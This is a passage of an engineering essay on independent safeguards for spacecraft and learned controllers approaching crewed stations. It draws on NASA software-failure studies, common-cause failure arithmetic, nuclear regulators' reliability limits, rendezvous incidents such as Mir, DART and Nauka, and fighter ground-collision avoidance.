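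A filter could in principle run on its own computer, because its only inputs are the proposed command, the vehicle's state and the limits. Like the gate device at a hold point, it would also need its own control over the thrusters and an independent source of position measurements.

Smallest-adjustment filters interfere least, but they need a program that solves an optimisation problem several times a second. A switching filter that uses a formula such as the stopping rule needs little more than a square root and a comparison to decide when to intervene, so engineers could test it much more thoroughly. A vehicle near a crewed station could use both, with the smallest-adjustment filter next to the learned controller and the switching filter on a safety computer, set to intervene later.

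## How often does flight software fail, and when do separate safeguards fail with it?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often flight software fails, but a NASA study shows what the failures have in common. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* sorts 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 by how the software went wrong. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting them from mission archives, aviation reports, books and other sources. An incident qualified if it caused deaths, ended or delayed a mission, cost money or came close to disaster, and if different software might have changed the outcome.

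Spacecraft account for 31 of the incidents, including the 2005 flight of DART, which ran into the satellite it was meant to approach. Rockets, aircraft and missiles account for another 18, and the remaining six are well-known medical and commercial cases, including the Therac-25 radiation machine. Prokop defines a software failure broadly. In all of these cases the program arguably did what its programmers had written, and the mistake lay in what they had known, assumed or been told.

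### Wrong output and silence

In 47 of the 55 incidents (85%) the software produced wrong output, and in the other 8 it stopped or fell far behind. Four of those 8 involved systems other than vehicles, namely a power grid, Amazon's cloud service, Facebook and the American system that sends notices to pilots. Without those four and the three medical machines, the software produced wrong output in 44 of 48 incidents (92%).

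Silent failures are probably more common in flight than these figures suggest, because a computer that crashes and restarts in time rarely causes an incident that would be included in a collection like this one. But an engineer deciding what to add to a vehicle's existing protection needs to know which failures got past it, and most of those produced wrong output.

The usual protection against a computer that goes silent is a watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm or restarts the computer if the computer stops resetting it. But a program can keep resetting its watchdog on schedule while steering a vehicle into a station. A safeguard that detects only silence would have missed at least 47 of the 55 failures. To catch failures like these, a safeguard has to check what the software is doing with the vehicle, as the safety computer on Europe's cargo ship did.

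*Software Common Mode Failure Incidence* (Prokop, 2022) lists rendezvous, along with launch and re-entry, among the riskiest phases for software failures, because mistakes have consequences so quickly. Most spacecraft rely on people to notice when the software misbehaves, which is hardest in those phases.

Restarting the computer would have helped in only 4 of the 55 incidents. Those four affected a Space Shuttle waiting for its first launch, a Patriot air-defence system, the power grid and Facebook, so none involved a vehicle in flight. In 2019, computer restarts shut down the Israeli lander Beresheet's engine during its descent to the Moon.

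In 22 of the 55 incidents (40%), extra code could have prevented the failure. For example, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communications in 2007 when they crossed the International Date Line. Tests that only check a program against its requirements can't find this kind of error, because nobody wrote a requirement for the situation. Prokop recommends testing with real sensors, deliberate faults and random inputs. But the NASA teams thought nobody could have foreseen 9 of the incidents with reasonable effort.

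These classifications depend on judgement. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023) attributed 30% of 47 incidents to missing code. If all those incidents stayed in the later collection, the rise to 40% means that all eight new cases involved missing code or that the teams reclassified some old ones. They did reclassify the Shuttle's 1981 fault, which the 2022 list marked as one that a restart would not fix. Wrong output accounted for between 85% and 88% of incidents in all three versions, but the versions share many cases, so this is weak confirmation.

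None of this gives a failure rate, because Prokop did not count the flights on which the software worked. The 31 spacecraft incidents would be about 3% of 1,000 missions or 0.3% of 10,000. The list also leaves out failures that companies have not disclosed. In 2022 the NASA team had studied 42 incidents but could publish only 24, because the other 18 were proprietary.

### Identical computers

Three identical computers protect a vehicle well against the failure of one. Their parts wear out at different times, and a particle of radiation usually disturbs only one computer, which the other two can outvote. But a software bug is in all three from the start. If they have the same inputs and stored values, they make the same mistake at the same moment, so voting doesn't detect it.

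*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes such a failure at NATS, Britain's air traffic control company. A hidden fault made a flight-data server shut itself down, and the backup server did the same because it ran the same software. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights.

Long service doesn't rule out a fault that disables every computer running the same software. When an Airbus A330 landed at Taipei in 2020, its three primary flight computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, and the crew had to stop the aircraft with manual braking. The software had completed more than 8.7 million flights without this problem. If a fault in shared code appears once in 8.7 million flights, all three computers fail together at that rate. Three computers that failed independently, each at that rate, would all fail on the same flight about once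 in 660 billion billion flights.

Engineers can give each copy of the software a different sensor, which helps if only a few exact values trigger the bug. The protection is limited, though, because two healthy sensors that measure the same distance will give nearly the same reading.

### Programs written separately

Another approach is to have separate teams write separate programs for the same task. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. According to Ashmore and colleagues, 27 students each wrote a program from the same requirements, and each program had to pass acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs through a million more tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times.

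A likely explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Changing the programming language may not help much with those parts. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson concluded in 1990, in a passage Prokop quotes, that it would not have "a major impact in reducing the incidence of faults". None of the 55 incidents in the NASA collection resulted from a programming language, compiler or operating system.

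Supporters of separate programs, including Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the students had not followed a strict enough process to keep their work independent. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that separate programs were useless. Ashmore and colleagues also point out that the experiments in this field used programs written by students and hobbyists, not software developed under the rigorous process that aircraft makers follow.

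That is a fair objection to applying the factor of ten to spacecraft, but we still can't assume that failures are independent, because even careful teams share requirements. When Boeing had separate teams write flight-control software for its planned 7J7 airliner, the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. A 2006 study by van der Meulen and Revilla of more than 36,000 programs from a programming website suggests that extra versions also help less as the individual programs become more reliable, although using different languages did make the programs more diverse.

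A 1985 experiment by Anderson and colleagues gives some idea of how much backup software can help. Professional programmers wrote a naval command system of about 8,000 lines that checked its own results and switched to a backup routine when a result failed the check. This dealt with 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74%. Anderson and colleagues blamed some of the misses on their prototype recovery mechanism, so a better one might have caught more. If a backup misses 26% of failures, adding it to a system that fails once in 1,000 uses reduces the rate to about once in 3,900, whereas two independent systems that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together only once in a million.

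### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose that a station has three safeguards against an arriving vehicle: a safety filter, a safety computer and a circuit that can block the thrusters. Each fails once in every 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

$$p^3 = (10^{-3})^3 = 10^{-9},$$

or one in a billion. Now suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of each safeguard's failures has a cause that disables all three. With $\beta$ at 5%, the chance becomes

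$$\beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^3 = 0.05 \times 10^{-3} + (0.95 \times 10^{-3})^3 \approx 5 \times 10^{-5}.$$

That is 5 in 100,000, which is 50,000 times worse. The real figure would be higher still if other causes could disable two safeguards at once. The 5% is only an example, but much smaller fractions also do a lot of damage:

| Failures with a shared cause | Two safeguards all fail | Three all fail | Four all fail |
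|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Once there are two safeguards, adding more with the same weakness barely reduces the risk unless shared causes of failure are extremely rare, whereas halving $\beta$ halves the risk.

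Three safeguards can get close to a one-in-a-billion chance of all failing together only if no more than about one failure in a million has a shared cause. Engineers would have to observe millions of failures to confirm a fraction that small. A safety case that multiplies the three safeguards' failure probabilities together therefore depends mostly on the fraction of failures with a shared cause, which nobody has measured.

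### Nuclear regulators' limits

Nuclear regulators have faced this problem for decades, because a reactor's shutdown system, like a spacecraft's safety computer, may have to work only a few times in its life. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits how reliable a plant's operator can claim its safety software is. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR's guide for its inspectors, sets the limit for a single computer-based safety system at one failure in 10,000 demands. Unless the operator makes a robust case for something better, the figure is about 3 failures in 10 demands. The 2008 edition set the same one-in-10,000 limit, and both editions allow for a stronger claim if software engineering improves.

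Testing can show with 99% confidence that a failure rate is no more than one in 10,000, but this takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. If each test simulated an hour's approach, one test rig would need more than five years, while a hundred rigs could finish in under three weeks. The tests would also have to cover the situations the system will meet in service, in the same proportions.

When a plant needs a failure probability below one in 10,000, ONR expects the second line of protection to be a simple hardware system. Its example is Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England that required a combined probability of one in 10 million. The designers typically reached this by multiplying one in 1,000 for the primary protection system by one in 10,000 for the secondary, which they justified because the secondary system was simple and built from hardware. ONR may accept two different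 computer systems as a special case, but it considers whether they fail independently an open question despite significant research.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) gives the common position of regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries. They treat with "extreme caution" any claim that a single system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. They also reject claiming one failure in 10,000 demands by combining four systems that each fail once in 10. Like NASA, they count firmware and programmable logic as software. They apply the same positions to machine learning, but a learned controller would probably get very little credit, since much of the evidence they ask for comes from reading and analysing the code.

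These limits do not apply to spacecraft. NASA's rule for catastrophic hazards is based on the number of failures, not their probability, so it avoids figures that can't be proved. But the count is misleading if one cause can disable all three controls. According to Prokop's 2022 slides, NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft leave each project to decide whether backups should be identical or different, based on its own safety analysis. The same slides quote the aircraft software standard DO-178C, which treats the use of different programs as protection in addition to full verification, because engineers usually can't measure how different the programs are.

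The nuclear limits are a sensible starting point for a vehicle near a crewed station. Under them, a designer could claim reliability for one well-tested safety computer and one simple circuit, but little or none for the learned controller or for a filter on the same processor. Sizewell B's figure of one in 10 million might then be achievable, provided the computer and the circuit shared nothing important.

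### What safeguards near a station may share

Sensors are the most obvious shared cause. Unexpected sensor input started 8 of the 55 incidents in the NASA collection. In one of these, in 2008, a cracked diode in a shared unit sent a different signal to each of a Space Shuttle's four main computers during fuelling, so no two agreed. The computers were working, but the redundancy didn't help because all four depended on the faulty unit.

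Modern sensors also contain programs. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software mentions a sensor with 16,000 lines of code for sensing and another 100,000 for communication. The program in the European cargo ship's safety computer had 15,000 lines. If a main computer and a safety computer both use that model of sensor, they share far more code than the safety program contains, even if everything else is separate. The regulators prefer safeguards that measure different things, such as temperature in one and pressure in the other. Near a station, one safeguard could use a laser on the vehicle and the other a radar on the station.

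A shared power supply can also make separate safeguards fail together, because a drop in voltage can restart every computer connected to it. An escape system needs electricity to run its computer and open the thruster valves, so it should have its own battery and wiring, as the European ship's did.

Errors in stored values caused 9 of the 55 incidents. Before the Gemini 5 flight in 1965, a programmer entered the Earth's rotation as 360 degrees in 24 hours instead of 360.98, and the capsule came down about 130 kilometres short. A second computer using the same number would have calculated the same wrong landing point. Prokop expects such errors to become more important as companies adapt software to each flight by changing its data rather than its code. Two teams can catch these errors if they obtain the values from different sources, but not if they check two copies of the same file.

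Requirements are harder to separate, because somebody has to decide what all the safeguards are for. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) recommends backups that are simpler than the main software and different from it, above all in their requirements and tests. For a learned controller, the safeguards should also be independent of the training simulator. If the simulator and the safety filter are both built on the assumption that the thrusters always deliver full braking, the controller will learn to rely on full braking and the filter will approve manoeuvres that need it. A separate team should therefore decide which thruster failures the safety computer has to handle, without starting from the simulator's list.

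Software updates can undo this separation after launch. If controllers send new software to the main computer and the safety computer through the same tool, one bad file or stolen password can affect both. Ashmore and colleagues suggest leaving an older version of the software on one of two computers as an easy way to keep some difference between them. This makes sense when the new version only improves performance, but not when it fixes a safety fault.

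A stricter option is to let engineers change the safety computer only through a cable on the ground. No faulty upload or compromised main computer could then reach it in flight, but controllers could not correct a wrong limit they discovered after launch.

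## What has happened when vehicles went wrong near other spacecraft?

There are detailed public accounts of two uncrewed vehicles hitting the spacecraft they were approaching. A Progress cargo ship struck the Russian station Mir in 1997, and NASA's DART struck a satellite in 2005. In 2021, a module that had just docked with the International Space Station turned the station upside down. In all three cases, nothing outside the failed part had both a correct measurement and the ability to act on it in time. In other cases, the vehicle rejected bad data and broke off its approach, or people on the ground found the fault before it caused an accident.

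### Progress M-34 and Mir, 1997

Progress ships normally docked with Mir using Kurs, an automatic radio system from Ukraine. According to NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision*, Kurs became too expensive for Russia, which turned to an existing manual system called TORU. With TORU, a cosmonaut on the station steers the ship by remote control while watching video from its camera. On 25 June 1997 Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliev, tested TORU by flying the undocked Progress M-34 back to the station.

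RSC Energia, the company responsible for Mir, found that the commander braked too late and didn't cancel the ship's sideways motion. Ryumin (1997), in *Valery Ryumin's comments at the STS-86 FRR*, presented this finding at a NASA review before the next Shuttle flight to the station. Energia had approved the test, so it had a reason to blame the commander, and the official commission had not yet finished its investigation. But Ryumin also admitted that controllers had been wrong to trust the commander's good results in a simulator and to agree to leave the flight engineer out of the operation.

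The camera picture made the task much harder. NASA's history of the joint programme quotes Tsibliev as saying that Mir looked very similar to the clouds below it. The astronaut Michael Foale, who was on board, explained that the image grew too slowly to show that the ship was moving too fast. His explanation fits the geometry, because the image of an object at distance $d$ grows by a fraction $v/d$ each second, where $v$ is the closing speed. At 400 metres, the image grows by 0.5% per second if the ship is closing at 2 metres per second and by 0.75% if it is closing at 3. At 100 metres, the faster ship's image grows by 3% per second, which is easier to see, but a ship that can brake at 0.02 metres per second squared needs 225 metres to stop from 3 metres per second.

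A direct measurement of distance and speed would have exposed the problem, but Ryumin acknowledged that the crew was not using all the on-board instruments that could monitor the approach independently. The other safeguard was the commander's judgement. According to Ryumin, the commander could still have put safety first when the ship was 400 metres away and moving too fast, but he continued. This safeguard therefore relied on the person who had made the flying errors to recognise them and stop.

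Tsibliev eventually fired the braking rockets, but too late. Progress hit a solar array on the Spektr module and then the module itself, puncturing its hull. The flight engineer, Aleksandr Lazutkin, cut through cables with Foale's help so they could seal off the module. This kept the rest of Mir from losing its air, but it left the station with only about half its power, as SpaceNews reports. The station was also spinning, and its computer was not working. Foale estimated how fast it was spinning by holding his thumb up against the stars, and controllers in Moscow used his estimate to fire Mir's engines and stop the spin.

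Furniss reported in Flightglobal soon after the accident that the previous Progress had got into a similar situation in March, and that the cosmonauts had fired its thrusters to avoid what would apparently have been a much worse collision. Yet Ryumin said in September that controllers had relied partly on the success of similar procedures in the past. If they counted the March flight as a success because the spacecraft hit nothing, they mistook a warning for evidence that the procedure worked.

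### DART and MUBLCOM, 2005

DART tested whether a spacecraft could find and approach a satellite without help from the ground. Its target was MUBLCOM, a working communications satellite that did not manoeuvre. NASA has not released the full investigation report because it contains export-controlled information, but NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* gives the main findings.

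The navigation software failed first. It kept an estimate of DART's position and speed and compared it with measurements. When the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver's readings. That receiver's speed measurement was always wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so the new estimate soon drifted away from the measurements and the software reset again. This happened about once every three minutes throughout the mission, and in three minutes an error of 0.6 metres per second adds up to 108 metres.

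The receiver's error alone would not have caused the cycle of resets. The DART team knew about the error but had never installed the correction. The navigation software was required to cope with errors of up to 2 metres per second, but it couldn't cope with a third of that. Late in development, somebody had also changed a setting, which made the software give too much weight to its own estimate. When investigators restored the original setting in a test, the resets stopped.

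DART carried another sensor, a laser device, that could have measured the distance correctly. It gave only the direction to the target at first, then distance as well within 200 metres. But the software would switch to the sensor's full measurements only if DART flew through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the target. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. It had an accurate direction to MUBLCOM but a badly wrong distance, so it flew straight at the satellite.

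The collision avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact, but it could not take effective action because, as the board found, it depended on the same navigation data as the guidance system. At impact, DART was approaching at 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation data put it 130 metres away and retreating. At that speed, DART would cover about 125 metres in 83 seconds, which might have been enough room to stop or turn aside. A simple distance limit that used readings directly from the laser sensor, and did not wait for the navigation software to reach the right waypoint, would have had a much better chance of preventing the collision.

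People on the ground couldn't intervene either, because DART's designers had given it no means of receiving commands. They had noticed irregularities in the navigation hours earlier, and later saw that DART was using too much fuel. NASA's overview describes the lack of a command link as consistent with the aim of demonstrating autonomy. The ability to receive a single "abort" command would have made DART slightly less autonomous, but might have prevented the collision.

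MUBLCOM survived without significant damage and resumed work after an automatic reset, though the impact pushed it into a higher orbit. DART used its remaining fuel to leave, as planned, but met none of its 14 objectives for the close approach. With a heavier vehicle or a more fragile target, the same sequence of errors could have caused a disaster.

### Nauka and the International Space Station, 2021

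Nauka, a 20-tonne Russian laboratory module, docked with the International Space Station on the morning of 29 July 2021. About three hours later, its thrusters began to fire while it was firmly attached to the station. *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire* reports that the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, blamed a short-lived software failure that caused the module to carry out a command to withdraw. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2021) for that day records only an "unplanned firing" that moved the station out of its normal orientation.

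Nobody could switch the thrusters off. Zebulon Scoville, the NASA flight director on duty, told the New York Times, in an account republished by the NZ Herald, that Nauka could take commands only directly from a ground station in Russia and would not pass over one for another 70 minutes. The crew could not command the module from inside the station because that connection did not exist yet, according to Scoville's posts, reproduced in *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire* (2021).

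The safeguard outside Nauka was the station's control system, which could only counter Nauka's thrust. Nauka overpowered the heavy gyroscopes that normally hold the station steady. The thrusters on Zvezda, another Russian module, then fired against it, but they were poorly placed. A thruster's turning effect is its force multiplied by the distance between its line of thrust and the station's centre of mass, so a weak thruster far out can turn the station more than a strong one close in. Controllers therefore added the thrusters of a docked Progress ship, which had more leverage.

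Ground controllers also locked the solar arrays, and the crew locked the radiators, to protect them from the strain. As the station turned, its antennas pointed the wrong way, and it lost contact with the ground twice, for four minutes and then for seven. Scoville declared a spacecraft emergency, his first in seven years as a flight director, which gave controllers access to extra antennas in the United States.

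Nauka's thrusters stopped firing after about 15 minutes. Scoville did not know why, though other reports said the module had run out of propellant. If so, no safeguard ended the emergency. The station turned through about 540 degrees and then back through 180, although NASA had first reported only 45 degrees. The rotation peaked at 0.56 degrees per second, at which a full turn takes nearly 11 minutes, and the astronauts felt almost nothing. Scoville said they were never in danger, and the station had no apparent damage.

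An inhibit on the thrusters would have addressed this fault. When the latches closed at docking, they could have opened a switch in the thrusters' power supply, and the crew could have closed the switch again before a planned departure. Nauka needed its thrusters until the latches closed, in case the docking failed. The danger came after the latches closed and before the command lines were connected, when Nauka could still fire its thrusters but the station could not command it to stop.

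### Cygnus in 2013 and Dragon in 2017

Navigation data caused trouble in two other approaches, and both ended harmlessly. On 22 September 2013, the American cargo ship Cygnus was making its first flight to the International Space Station. About 15 kilometres away, it received navigation data from the station that its software didn't expect. It rejected the data and so had to break off the approach, according to the operator, Orbital Sciences, in NASASpaceflight's *Cygnus delays ISS berthing following GPS discrepancy* (2013).

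The cause was a mismatch in dates between Cygnus and the station, which had used different versions of the GPS week count. NASASpaceflight describes one version as starting in 1980 and the other about 20 years later. The GPS signal gives the week as a number that returns to zero after 1,024 weeks, or 19.6 years, so the week of the approach was number 1,759 in one version and 735 in the other.

The safeguard, a check on incoming data, worked. Clark (2013), in *Cygnus rendezvous aborted due to data link issue*, reports that Cygnus passed about 4 kilometres below the station. Engineers corrected the software quickly, and Dunn (2013), in *Longer delay for space station delivery mission*, quotes a NASA manager calling it a "very small, simple fix". Cygnus then waited for a crewed ship to arrive. NASA cleared Cygnus to approach a week after the first attempt, once it had shown that it could navigate,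 lock on to the station and abort.

On 22 February 2017, the Dragon cargo ship aborted its approach about 1.2 kilometres below the station, where it was using relative GPS. According to NASA's *SpaceX Dragon Rendezvous and Docking Waved Off for Today*, its on-board computers triggered the abort after finding an incorrect value in the data about its position relative to the station.

The abort sent Dragon on a path around the station that set up another attempt 24 hours later. A NASA spokesman said on NASA TV that the ship "did exactly what it was designed to do" (Los Angeles Times, 2017), but NASA did not explain where the wrong value had come from. The crew captured Dragon the next day.

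Both ships were still outside the approach ellipsoid, which reaches about a kilometre below the station. Spaceflight101's *Dragon Cargo Craft aborts ISS Rendezvous, New Attempt Thursday* places Dragon 1,200 metres below the station when it aborted, and Cygnus was much further out. Neither had to stop in front of a docking port, because the station's rules had kept them on paths that would miss the station if they did nothing more.

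The errors may also have been easier to catch than DART's. A week number that is wrong by 1,024 fails almost any plausibility check, but a speed that is wrong by 0.6 metres per second looks reasonable, and under DART's requirements its designers had to accept even larger errors. Cygnus's success is therefore good evidence that a simple check can stop an obvious error, but weak evidence that it can stop a small one. Dragon's success is harder to judge without knowing what the value was or what the computers compared it with.

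These flights also provide little evidence about separate safety computers. In both cases, the published accounts credit the ship's own computers and do not mention an independent machine like the one on Europe's cargo ship. The check may have run alongside the software it protected, which would be the weakest grade of separation. That was enough here because the bad number came from outside the check and the computer was working properly.

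### Starliner's uncrewed flight, 2019

Boeing's Starliner capsule had two serious software errors on its first flight in December 2019. The uncrewed capsule was supposed to dock with the International Space Station. According to NASA's account of the review that followed, Starliner read the time from its rocket before the rocket had set its clock for launch. After separating from the rocket, the capsule behaved as if it were at a different point in the mission and did not carry out the correct manoeuvres.

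Nothing on board corrected the clock. Controllers tried to intervene, but radio interference repeatedly disrupted their link to the capsule. Starliner did not reach the station but landed safely two days after launch.

After the clock problem, people at Boeing and NASA checked the software for later phases of the flight while the capsule was still in orbit, and found the other error before it could do any harm. It was in the sequence for separating the crew capsule from its service module, the section that carries most of the engines and is discarded before landing. A service module that fires the wrong thrusters just after separation can come back and hit the capsule. The team sent up a correction, and the separation went well.

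This was a good catch, but it depended on luck. The team was searching because a different fault had already spoiled the mission. If the clock had worked, Starliner would have gone on to the station, and perhaps nobody would have rechecked the separation software before the capsule came home. A review can also protect against an error that appears within seconds only if it finds the error beforehand.

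The review team recommended 61 actions, including better full-flight tests on equipment similar enough to the real spacecraft to reveal such errors. NASA classified the flight as a "high visibility close call", a label it had used about 24 times since 2004. On Starliner's crewed flight in 2024, the trouble near the station came from the thrusters rather than the clock.

### Two vehicles in 2026

Another Progress reached the International Space Station in March 2026 using TORU, the manual system involved in the Mir collision. One of the two Kurs antennas on Progress MS-33 had failed to unfold after launch (Zak, *Progress MS-33 to re-supply the ISS*). Live Science's *Russian rocket en route to ISS suffers major antenna glitch* quotes NASA's plan for cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov to pilot the ship if controllers couldn't free the antenna.

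A person with a second control system provided a backup that did not depend on the failed antenna, and it worked. The ship still approached automatically and stopped 180 metres from the station, Kud-Sverchkov said in Nezavisimaya Gazeta's *Командир МКС рассказал, как прошла ручная стыковка корабля «Прогресс» со станцией* (2026). Mission control allowed him to take over and dock it only after it stopped. He had known in advance that he would have to fly the ship, and said that it responded almost exactly as the simulator had.

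The hold is the most useful difference from 1997, when Tsibliev had to judge the speed of a ship that was already moving too fast. Kud-Sverchkov started with a ship that had stopped at a known distance, and mission control could have withheld its "go" if the ship had not stopped properly. One success cannot show that the manual system is safe, but the hold removed the situation in which Tsibliev had failed.

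The other case involved LINK, a servicing spacecraft that the American company Katalyst Space built in less than a year. It was supposed to grab NASA's Swift telescope, which was sinking towards the atmosphere, and raise its orbit. LINK launched on 3 July 2026, but then had trouble controlling its orientation. NASA and Katalyst called off the capture and decided to attempt only a close approach.

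The safeguard was again a decision by people on the ground. That decision gave up the telescope's best chance of survival. NASA expected Swift to re-enter the atmosphere later in the year, so a collision would have mattered less than usual, though it could have created debris. *LINK spacecraft gets close to NASA's Swift Observatory, but not close enough* (Dinner, 2026) reports that LINK got near Swift but could not save it. *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets* (Smith, 2026) reports that by 23 September LINK was itself about to re-enter. The LINK mission provides little evidence about automatic limits, because its controllers already knew about the fault and had weeks to decide.

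### Counting approaches to the station

These cases are a poor guide to how often approaches fail, because ordinary dockings attract little attention. The International Space Station's record is a better measure, but no agency appears to publish a total for automated approaches. Flight numbers give a rough total. The Indian Express' *Fresh food and fuel arrive as Russian spacecraft docks with ISS* (2026) reports that Progress 96 docked on 19 September 2026. Earlier in the year, Spaceflight Now's *NASA crew briefly shelters inside Dragon capsule* (2026) listed the 34th Dragon in the regular cargo series and the 12th in the regular crew series among the ships at the station.

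These three series total 142 flights. Three Progress ships and one Dragon were lost before reaching the station, which leaves 138. Cosmonauts docked some of the remaining Progress ships by hand, so about 130 automated approaches is a cautious estimate. Adding Soyuz, Cygnus, test and private Dragon flights, and the European and Japanese cargo ships would probably take the total above 200. Nobody has reported an automated approach to the station that ended in a collision.

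Zero collisions doesn't mean zero risk. Suppose that every approach has the same chance $p$ of ending in a collision, and that the approaches are independent. The chance of $N$ approaches without a collision is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record that long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

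The bound is about 2.3%, or one collision in 43 approaches, if $N$ is 130, and one in 83 if $N$ is 250. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. To demonstrate a rate below 1 in 10,000, the limit that European guidelines set for satellite servicing, the station would need about 30,000 approaches without a collision, which would take 2,500 years at a dozen approaches a year.

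Progress and Dragon have different sensors and software, so the bound of one in 43 applies to the mix of ships and may be too low for any one of them. Dragon's 12 regular crew flights alone would be consistent with a collision rate as high as 22%. Engineers are confident in these ships mainly because of analysis and tests, and because approaches that went wrong have ended in a hold or an abort.

A long clean record can also make people less careful. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, studied five losses and found complacency in all of them. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had navigated between planets successfully for 30 years before it lost Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, and by then many people there regarded orbiting Mars as routine. Recovering SOHO, a solar observatory, from emergency mode twice made its operators overconfident before they lost contact with it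 in 1998.

### Applying the record to learned controllers

No learned controller has guided a spacecraft near another one, so $N$ is zero for such controllers and the formula allows any collision rate up to 100%. A company could not count the station's 130 approaches, because they tested other software. It could fly its own approaches, but retraining a network may change behaviour that the engineers did not mean to change. After retraining, the count would have to start again unless there was strong evidence that the old and new versions behave alike. Updating hand-written software poses the same problem, but engineers can often trace which parts of the program an update affects.

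The station's record reflects a system of ships, controllers, crews, hold points and abort rules. Dragon's 2017 approach counts as a success even though its navigation data were wrong, because another part of the system dealt with the error. A learned controller could operate under the same protections and still have more collisions if it needed them more often. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 100 times it has to act. A conventional controller that needs it in one approach in 100 would have one collision in 10,000 approaches, while a learned controller that needs it in one approach in five would have one in 500.

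The station's clean record doesn't show how good the safeguards are, because they have seldom had to act. Even if a safeguard has worked all ten times it was needed, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Tests in which engineers introduce faults at a safe distance would give much more information than another hundred uneventful dockings.

Simulators can run 30,000 approaches in days and are useful for finding mistakes, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulator. DART's developers had tested its navigation with a simulated GPS receiver that measured speed perfectly. They could have run a million approaches with that model without seeing the error that helped to send DART into its target.

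## How have independent safeguards performed in aircraft, rockets and medical machines?

Aircraft, rockets and medical machines provide better evidence than spacecraft of how safeguards perform when they are needed. An automatic system on American fighters has pulled about a dozen aircraft out of dives that would probably have killed their pilots. Rockets carry independent units that destroy them if they go off course. In 2023 one such unit gave the right command, but the rocket took too long to break up. In the 1980s a radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses after its maker left out hardware safeguards that earlier models had.

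### Ground-collision avoidance on fighters

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded and his instructor shouted over the radio, but he could not respond. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

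Auto GCAS always uses the same recovery on an F-16, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if this recovery started now, and compares that path with a stored map of terrain heights plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is going to clear the ground. Auto GCAS is therefore a switching filter with a human pilot as the main controller and a simulated backup manoeuvre.

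Timing an automatic recovery is difficult because a fighter pilot may have good reasons to dive at the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers decided that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still work. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 550 knots loses nearly 1,000 feet in that time.

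Auto GCAS is required first to do no harm, second not to interfere, and only third to prevent collisions. To avoid doing harm, it does not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the recovery, or when equipment it depends on has failed. If its reading of which way is up were wrong, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To avoid interfering, it stays inactive during landings. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

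### The fighters' record

Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the company helped to develop, with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably an older count. Neither total seems to include an F-22 in Alaska whose pilot reportedly became disoriented in June 2020. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* says that the F-22 would probably have crashed without its version of the software.

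AFRL says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by pilots flying working aircraft into the ground. The saves alone can't support a figure that high, because even after 12 successes in 12 emergencies, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

The best-documented losses involve aircraft without the system. In December 2020 an F-16 crashed at night in Michigan, killing its pilot. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) attributes the crash to the pilot's failure to recover from spatial disorientation, or losing track of which way is up. When the aircraft was at 7,500 feet in a 45-degree dive, an immediate 7g pull would have recovered it within about 2,000 feet, but the pilot pulled no more than an estimated 4g and the dive grew steeper.

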